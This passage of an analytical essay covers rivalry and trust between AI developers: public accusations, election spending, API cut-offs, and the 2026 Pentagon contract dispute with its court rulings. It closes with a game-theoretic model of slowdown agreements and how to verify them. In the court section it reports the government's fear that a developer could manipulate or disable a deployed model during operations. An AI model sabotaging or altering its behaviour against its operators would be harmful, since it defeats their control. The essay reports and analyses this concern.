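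Altman's complaint about price was weak. Claude had a free plan, and its basic subscription cost $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT Plus, though OpenAI also sold a cheaper plan. His claim in the same post that "More Texans use ChatGPT for free than total people use Claude in the US", which Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* also quotes, is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without a figure for Claude's American users. Goldman put ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million, about a tenth of the world's population. At that rate, about 3 million Texans would use it, and Americans probably use it much more than average.

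### What an accusation of lying does

AI developers routinely make statements that competitors cannot check, such as that a model passed its safety tests. How much competitors can trust such a statement depends on how often the developer tells the truth. Suppose that half of all new models are safe, that honest companies announce that a model is safe if and only if it is, and that dishonest companies always announce it. If 90% of companies are honest, then out of 100 models, all 50 safe ones and 5 unsafe ones are announced as safe, so a competitor can be 91% confident that an announcement is true. If only half of companies are honest, 25 unsafe models are announced as safe, and confidence falls to 67%.

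An accusation of lying makes the second case seem more likely, even if the accusation is false. It can also damage the accuser, because people who think the charge is unfair will trust the accuser less afterward. When Altman and Amodei each call the other dishonest, an outsider who cannot tell who is right may reasonably trust both a little less. The damage probably matters most among employees, who would have to do any joint work and who hear their own leader's version far more often than the rival's.

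Criticism can also support a norm. Public exposure is one of the few penalties for breaking the Asilomar principles, and competitors are good at catching each other because they understand the technology and have a strong reason to look. Their criticism is most useful when it identifies a specific act that others can verify. The commercials exaggerated, but they did some good by leading Altman to say publicly that OpenAI would "obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them", a statement people can quote if OpenAI ever does.

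The remarks about tobacco and Stalin have no such use. OpenAI cannot disprove them by changing what it does, and it could not answer them until somebody leaked them, because Amodei made them privately.

### Two networks of election money

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single national standard for AI that overrides state laws. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

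Brockman's other $25 million gift, which Amodei called evil, went to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported that Brockman and two other donors gave more than half of what the super PAC raised in the second half of 2025. Amodei was therefore right about the donation, but calling it evil is a moral and political judgement.

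Public First, a rival network that favors stronger safeguards, launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, the company said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (Anthropic, 2026).

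Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift differently, as going to a group that was backing congressional candidates. The restriction may well be genuine, but it achieves less than it appears to. If an organisation has $10 million of unrestricted money and receives $20 million for education, it can spend the $20 million on education it would have paid for anyway and put all of its own $10 million into elections.

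In June 2026, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that Brockman, its president, had donated in a personal capacity and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The distinction is legally sound and resembles the one Judge Lin drew between OpenAI and its recruits. But a rival deciding whether to trust OpenAI need not apply a court's standard. Brockman helps run the company, and his money went to a network fighting the kind of regulation Anthropic supports.

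OpenAI's employees were not satisfied either. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half of it in 2026. In June, Brockman told staff he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The second $25 million had not arrived in the first half of the year. In July, some of the company's staff pledged a total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. The alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's change of mind. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages about the dispute.

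The two sides' policies are closer than their spending suggests. Both networks support some safeguards, including protections for children, and they disagree mainly about whether federal law should override state laws. By September, OpenAI's head of global affairs was calling for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

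### What the money bought

The networks' biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, on 23 June. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a total of $19 million for his side, apparently because it includes other pro-safety groups.

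Bores, whom Public First had supported, came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, told both companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue much the same AI regulation that had led Leading the Future to oppose Bores.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the real audience was other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that pushing regulation without the industry's input would bring millions of dollars in attack ads, while Public First wanted to show them that they would have support. He also thought that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not been promoting state AI laws. Public First was in turn a response to Leading the Future, so each camp can say that the other started the fight.

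After June, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, about 42% of it into Bores's race, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He attributes this to public anger about data centres and the threat to jobs. The table covers the New York race and four of the competitive contests that Sataua tallied after election day, 3 November.

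| Race | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (Democratic primary) | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with an allied pro-data-centre group | | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida 25th | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
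| Montana 1st | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska Senate | | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

In Florida the network that wants light regulation paid for the Democrat and the pro-safety network paid for the Republican, so the dispute does not follow party lines. Graham's opponent attacked her over the AI money, calling her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, but Republicans did badly overall. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. The results are weak evidence about the money's effect because many of these candidates would probably have lost without it.

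AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that wants tighter limits on such spending, counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to groups affiliated with the industry. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

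A company can support a law that would bind both itself and its rivals without violating the cooperative norm. Doing so may be the best way to serve the norm, because a law removes the advantage of cutting corners. Anthropic can describe its $40 million in these terms. Its critics reply that a company can also favor rules it finds easier to meet than its competitors do. Spending millions to end the career of a legislator who wrote a safety law is harder to reconcile with the norm, though Leading the Future would say it wants one good national law rather than fifty bad state laws.

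### Cutting off Claude

Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Competitors can also buy access, subject to the seller's terms. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5, its next major model, six days later.

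Christopher Nulty, an Anthropic spokesman, told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the GPT-5 launch, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The terms forbid customers to reverse engineer Claude or use it to build competing products. Wired's sources said OpenAI had also connected Claude to internal tools and was comparing it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and safety, including how each handled prompts about child abuse, self-harm and defamation.

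In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, Hannah Wong, OpenAI's communications chief, replied that it was "industry standard" to test other companies' models "to benchmark progress and improve safety". She said the decision was disappointing because OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic. Her statement did not address the complaint about Claude Code, and both companies may have been right on the points they raised.

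Nulty said that Anthropic would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* noted that the company did not explain how the restriction would affect that work. The uncertainty matters because a safety test can also help OpenAI compete. If OpenAI's engineers find that Claude handles questions about self-harm better than their own model and then copy its approach, they make ChatGPT both safer and more competitive. Anthropic, the company with the most to lose from such a test, decides whether to allow it. The exception still worked to some degree, since later that month the two companies published tests of each other's models.

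Anthropic also sharply reduced the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. In January 2026, xAI's staff reportedly lost access to Claude in Cursor, a coding tool, and an xAI co-founder told them that Anthropic was applying the policy to all its major competitors.

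Anthropic was within its rights each time, since no company is obliged to help a rival write competing software, and ordinary competition explains the decisions well enough. A cut-off also damages trust in companies' statements less than an accusation of lying does, because Anthropic gave its reason in the OpenAI case and pointed to a written rule. But it shows competitors that access they depend on can disappear quickly. An outside safety team that needs a rival's model for a six-month study would want a contract for that period that the rival's commercial staff could not revoke.

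## The Pentagon contract of February 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were still at odds over the Super Bowl commercials when the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and within hours OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. The lawsuits and hiring raids were mostly about money, staff and old promises. This dispute is the most direct test of the cooperative norm because one developer gave up business on stated ethical grounds and a rival had to decide whether to take it.

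### From the demand to the deal

The fullest record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin, who also dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI, ruled on Anthropic's challenge to the government. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military customers use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

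In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The two sides exchanged drafts by email for months, and Lin's order describes the private talks as consistently respectful. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts.

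Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to exclude suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and bar it from working with the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential, to take Claude without the limits.

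On Thursday Amodei refused. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. He gave different reasons for the two limits. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, he wrote, and AI could assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. Better models would make this surveillance worse. He did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle, but he thought current models were too unreliable to run them, so better models might remove his objection.

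That evening Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff that "this is an issue for the whole industry", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He said OpenAI had long believed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI was also seeking a contract for classified work, which Axios noted could let it replace Anthropic. Newser's *OpenAI Chief Jumps Into Pentagon-Anthropic AI Fray*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Altman saw the dispute as mainly about who makes the decisions, and thought a private company could not outrank an elected government.

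On Friday at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic promised to go to court and thanked "industry peers", among others, for their support. Later that day, hours after an all-staff meeting, OpenAI announced its own deal, according to Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

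### The terms each company wanted

On Saturday OpenAI published part of its contract, and on Monday it added new wording. The table compares the published terms and the new wording with the limits Anthropic had wanted to keep.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract, 27 February | OpenAI's amendment, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
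| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | No change |
| Means of enforcement | A usage policy | OpenAI hosts the models and runs its own safety software, with cleared staff involved | No change |

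OpenAI's first surveillance clause was weak because it relied on existing law, which Amodei complained allowed too much. If an agency legally bought phone-location records for a million Americans and asked a model to work out who attended a protest, the original clause might not have prevented it. The amended clause would, because it covers "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI also says the Pentagon agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

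That is close to Anthropic's position, but the amendment prohibits only intentional surveillance. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon by email that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The weapons clause adds little because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI relies instead on keeping its models in data centres, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This argument is convincing for a drone that may lose its radio link, but less so for a system with a reliable connection. OpenAI also says that under the contract the Pentagon must follow current surveillance and weapons rules even if the government later loosens them. However, the published wording specifies a dated version of only one rule, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

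OpenAI does better on enforcement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says OpenAI can check independently whether the military is respecting the company's limits, and can end the contract if it is not. Anthropic's usage policy was purely contractual, and the company could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude nor shut down a model once the military had it. Anthropic was defending a clear promise that it could not verify, but such a promise still has some value because it tells officials what they may not do and gives any who have doubts something to cite.

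It is unclear whether Anthropic could have had the same deal. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted a "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He was defending the government, but his account is plausible, at least for the original terms. Both sides could have agreed on wording that tied the limits to current law and still disagreed about whether current law was adequate. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the deal.

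### Altman's regret and Amodei's memo

Altman conceded on X on Saturday night that the deal "was definitely rushed", but said OpenAI had moved quickly to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, dismissed the additional restrictions as "window dressing". When he announced the amendment on Monday, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "genuinely trying to de-escalate things", but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Fortune, 2026).

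Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Amodei wrote to Anthropic's employees that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". The Information published the memo on 4 March. According to The Decoder, he accused Altman of making it easier for the government to punish Anthropic by "undercutting our public support". He also accused Altman of publicly supporting Anthropic's limits while signing, behind the scenes, a contract that undermined them.

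The accusation of double-dealing is only partly fair. Altman had told his staff about the negotiations in the same memo in which he backed the limits, and the press had reported both before the deal. But he had not disclosed the terms, which included the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused.

On 5 March, Amodei apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was already out of date, but he did not withdraw any particular accusation or mention Altman. He was also trying to repair relations with the Pentagon, which had sent the formal designation letter the day before.

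OpenAI had answered most of the memo's substance before it leaked. Its published account of the contract describes specific controls, including filters it can update and safety researchers who stay involved, so "theater" was an unfair description of the whole arrangement. But the criticism had some force against the first surveillance clause, and OpenAI strengthened that clause within three days, which suggests that people there agreed. The same account claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, "including Anthropic's". That claim is defensible for technical controls but doubtful for the wording on weapons, and it was an odd one to advertise while trying to calm the dispute.

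The memo, in which Anthropic's chief executive had privately expressed anger at a competitor, also hurt the company because the government cited it in court as evidence of Anthropic's hostility. Lin noted that the memo became public only after Hegseth signed the designation, so it could not have been a reason for the designation.

### Undercutting or de-escalation

One reading is that OpenAI undercut Anthropic's refusal to concede. Altman's memo shows he knew that Anthropic's deadline was approaching as he negotiated. Lin's order shows that Hegseth used the existence of other suppliers as a threat, and a supplier that signs on the day of the deadline makes the next such threat more believable. The amendment also counts against OpenAI, which could presumably have asked for the better surveillance wording before it signed.

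Trump and Hegseth had already announced Anthropic's punishment when OpenAI signed, so OpenAI's signature did not cause it. The government may have been bolder because it expected OpenAI to sign, but it already had another supplier in xAI, which had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Michael evidently didn't regard OpenAI as a complete replacement for Anthropic.

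On the other reading, OpenAI won similar limits by different means and tried, unsuccessfully, to end the dispute. The main evidence is the text of the amended contract, which outsiders can compare with Anthropic's demands. OpenAI also says it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It says it told the government that it opposed the supply chain label, and Altman said he had urged officials not to punish Anthropic, according to SFist (2026). These are OpenAI's own accounts of private conversations.

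Both readings are probably partly right. OpenAI wanted the contract, and it also had good reason to dislike a government that blacklisted AI companies, since it might be next. It broke no promise, because it had never agreed to stay out if Anthropic refused. It also did not clearly violate the Asilomar principle against cutting corners on safety. The weaker weapons clause comes closer to a violation than anything in the surveillance dispute, because Anthropic's objection on weapons was about reliability.

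The better criticism is that OpenAI could have waited a week, which would have let it obtain the amended terms before signing and given Anthropic time to finish its own talks. Altman himself said that OpenAI should not have rushed. He had told his staff on Thursday that the dispute concerned the whole industry, and OpenAI had a deal by Friday night. Whatever OpenAI gained by breaking ranks, a competitor would reasonably give less weight to his next statement of solidarity.

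### Support from rivals' employees

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Lin heard the challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and to a designation under an older procurement law. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge to a second designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security.

Employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it in court, but the companies themselves were more cautious. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage the people who best understand the technology from discussing its dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in Washington in their personal capacities in March and April. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*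 lists no brief from OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI in its own name. Four technology trade groups supported Anthropic in a joint filing (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Such groups allow member companies to help without each having to confront the government.

OpenAI's public opposition to the label still mattered, because the company had just signed a contract with the department it was criticising. Filing a brief would have been riskier for OpenAI and carried more weight in court. The employees took a personal risk on behalf of a competitor. That is stronger evidence that the cooperative norm survives among researchers than that their employers follow it.

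### Two courts, two answers

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and argued that it could not trust a company that criticised it through the press. Lin found that officials were punishing Anthropic for its speech. She thought their fear of sabotage was hard to reconcile with Michael's email of 4 March, or with the government's work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model it was using for cybersecurity.

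On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The older law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law more broadly, to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the military wants, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. It answered the point about deployed models by observing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

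The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against criticism, while the majority in Washington thought it was rejecting a supplier that would not accept an essential term. The majority's explanation fits the months of negotiation over that term, but it explains less well why Trump and Hegseth announced sweeping penalties on social media before anyone had completed the formal process.

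The majority's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI. OpenAI says it keeps full control of the safety software around its models and can update it while the military is using them, which gives it more direct power to block a task than Anthropic had over a deployed copy of Claude. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement from OpenAI, with which it had not quarrelled. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the Pentagon later asked OpenAI to drop its surveillance clause, the company would face the same choice Anthropic faced in February, and the government would now have a court ruling on its side.

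Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it half or more of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. Some of that business goes to competitors. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The government was not united behind the blacklist. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon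 Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

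## How much trust an agreement between rivals needs

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it could not stop OpenAI from signing a contract the next day. A developer that slows down training new models takes a similar risk, because its rivals can continue at full speed. A simple two-company model shows how much a developer would have to trust a rival before an agreement to slow down made sense, given assumptions about what each side could gain or lose.

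### The trust threshold

Suppose two companies agree to limit how fast they train new models. Each then either keeps to the agreed pace or secretly races, without knowing what the other is doing. The table gives one company's payoff in each case, in arbitrary units.

| | The rival holds | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds | a = 10 | s = 0 |
| The company races | d = 8 | b = 4 |

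If p is the chance that the rival holds, then holding is worth pa + (1 − p)s on average, and racing is worth pd + (1 − p)b. As long as a is greater than d, holding pays when

p ≥ (b − s) / ((a − d) + (b − s)).

The company loses b − s by holding if the rival races, and gains a − d by holding if the rival holds too. Here the loss is 4 and the gain is 2, so p must be at least 4/6, or 0.67. If the company thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not, holding is worth 5 and racing is worth 6. It should then race, even though it would much prefer that both held.

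Now suppose that racing against a rival that holds is worth 12 instead of 8, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market. Even a company that is certain its rival will hold does better by racing, so no amount of trust is enough to sustain the agreement. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

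So trust can only help if a is greater than d. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn interviewed about the Asilomar principles in 2017, thought the only reason to race at the expense of safety was a belief that you would get a disproportionate share of the benefits. In the model, that means believing d is greater than a. Some chief executives say they don't believe this. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Hassabis as answering "I think so" in January 2026 when asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such remarks are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if it could cheat undetected.

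Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that people who favour racing overestimate its benefits and underestimate its dangers, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, d is lower than it seems, and p depends partly on the company's own actions.

### What changes the threshold

The payoffs above are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones and they surely differ between companies. The model is more useful for working out which changes would help.

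Three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust itself, which is p in the model. The others correspond to the four payoffs:

- The gains from mutual cooperation are large (a is high).
- A company loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not (s is high).
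- A company gains little by betraying a rival that cooperates (d is low).
- Both lose a lot if neither cooperates (b is low).

Changing any one of the four starting payoffs by two points in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the trust threshold from 0.67 to 0.50.

Hostility can raise the amount of trust an agreement needs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of an AI race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. As Askell and colleagues summarise it, developers take more risks when they have a close competitor, and enmity adds to the problem by making it worse to lose to the other side. If a chief executive dislikes a rival so much that losing to it would be worth −4 instead of 0, the threshold of trust rises from 0.67 to 0.80, even though the rival is no less trustworthy than before.

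Fear of a catastrophe, by contrast, reduces the trust needed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms whose race may end in a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. Each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. In one of their examples, the chance of disaster per unit of time is ten times the rate at which the firms discount future profits. Relative to its current profits, a firm gets about 10 if both stop now, 1.2 if both race forever and 0.7 if it stops and the rival never does. If it waits for proof that the rival has stopped before stopping itself, it gets about 5.5. With these payoffs, the formula above gives a threshold of about 0.09, so two firms that agree they are probably heading for ruin can cooperate with very little trust. But developers disagree about how likely ruin is, and a company that thinks its rivals underrate the danger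 has good reason to expect them to race.

Money already committed may also make holding less attractive. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argues that investors who have bet on speed will not let companies slow down. This is a serious obstacle, but a developer that trains more slowly can still use its computers to serve customers or do safety research.

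Askell and colleagues point out that if one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and that distrust builds in the same way. They suggest that some forgiveness is useful because a misunderstanding could otherwise lead each company to trust the other less and less.

### What verification adds

Suppose inspectors catch a racing company in time with probability v. If they do, the agreement ends and both companies race and get b. With v = 0.5, a company that races against one that holds gets 8 half the time and 4 the other half, or 6 on average. The company that holds gets 2 on average instead of 0. Verification reduces both the reward for cheating and the harm to the honest side, so the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.33. In the prisoner's dilemma with d = 12, cheating against a company that holds now yields 8 on average, less than the 10 each company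 gets when both hold, so an agreement becomes workable with a threshold of 0.50.

Each of the five main frontier developers has four rivals. If one company racing is enough to spoil the agreement and the four rivals decide independently, the chance that they all keep the agreement is the product of their individual chances. A company that needs that chance to be 0.67 must trust each rival at about 0.90, the fourth root of 0.67.

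| Chance of catching a racer in time | Threshold if d = 8 | Each of four rivals | Threshold if d = 12 | Each of four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | No trust is enough | No trust is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Assuming that developers act independently probably makes an agreement look harder to sustain than it is. Developers watch each other and face similar pressures, so they may well all keep the agreement or all race. But adding rivals, such as the leading Chinese companies, would make an agreement harder. With ten rivals and no inspections, each would need to be about 96% reliable.

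Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse honest companies 10% of the time and the agreement then collapses, the payoff when both companies hold falls from 10 to 9.4. With v = 0.5, one threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.37 and the other from 0.50 to 0.59.

The model leaves out much else. Askell and colleagues list some weaknesses of their own similar model: companies can cooperate partially, fall short unintentionally, and disagree about whether someone has broken an unclear agreement. They also note that real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because a company that cheats can expect retaliation. This helps less if progress becomes so fast that the first company to cheat wins before anyone can retaliate.

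### Catching a racer in time

Inspections are useful only if they reveal cheating while the other companies can still respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this by letting a company hide its newest models for a fixed period before release. If the safe pace of development is half of full speed and a company can race undetected for six months, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival cannot close that gap by starting to race.

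Whether an agreement to slow down can survive this delay depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, no agreement survives, however open the companies are. When it is high, an agreement can survive any delay. In between, an agreement can survive only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, and give METR, a research group that tests AI models, as an example.

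An agreement may also get harder to police as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that both pause AI development while their stocks of computers keep growing. In its main example, the country that is behind starts six months back and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the pause on the first day. Computing power doubles every six months, so after two years it would need only 5.7 months, which leaves the other side less time to react. In month 19 the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and from then on enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

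Gan's numbers come from an assumed scenario, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact dates. The effect is also stronger between close rivals. If the trailing country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Frontier companies are often within months of each other, which suggests that an agreement among them would need more frequent checks than one between a clear leader and a distant follower.

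More transparency can sometimes do harm. Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that teams that know more about each other's capabilities may take more risks, since a team that learns it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. In *Racing to Ruin*, when firms can learn sooner that a rival has stopped, each is more tempted to keep racing until it hears that the other has. With the numbers used earlier, if news travels 60% faster, the trust needed for both firms to stop together rises from about 0.09 to 0.11, but the trust needed for one firm to stop first falls from about 0.17 to 0.13, because its rival will find out and follow sooner. An agreement could reduce this problem by setting a date for everyone to stop and having inspectors look for companies that carry on.

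### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are the easiest to monitor because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries declare their computers, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training runs take place in audited facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical methods for checking compliance did not exist yet, but that physical inspections of data centres could often be used instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which drew on 18 expert interviews, examines how to combine methods so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses.

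Research is harder to inspect because a new idea can improve a model without more computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently push the frontier. Inspectors should therefore be able to watch the computers and keep track of a small number of experts. The paper also predicts that AI will automate much of the research. Inspectors would then have fewer people to question, though the automated researchers would still need computers.

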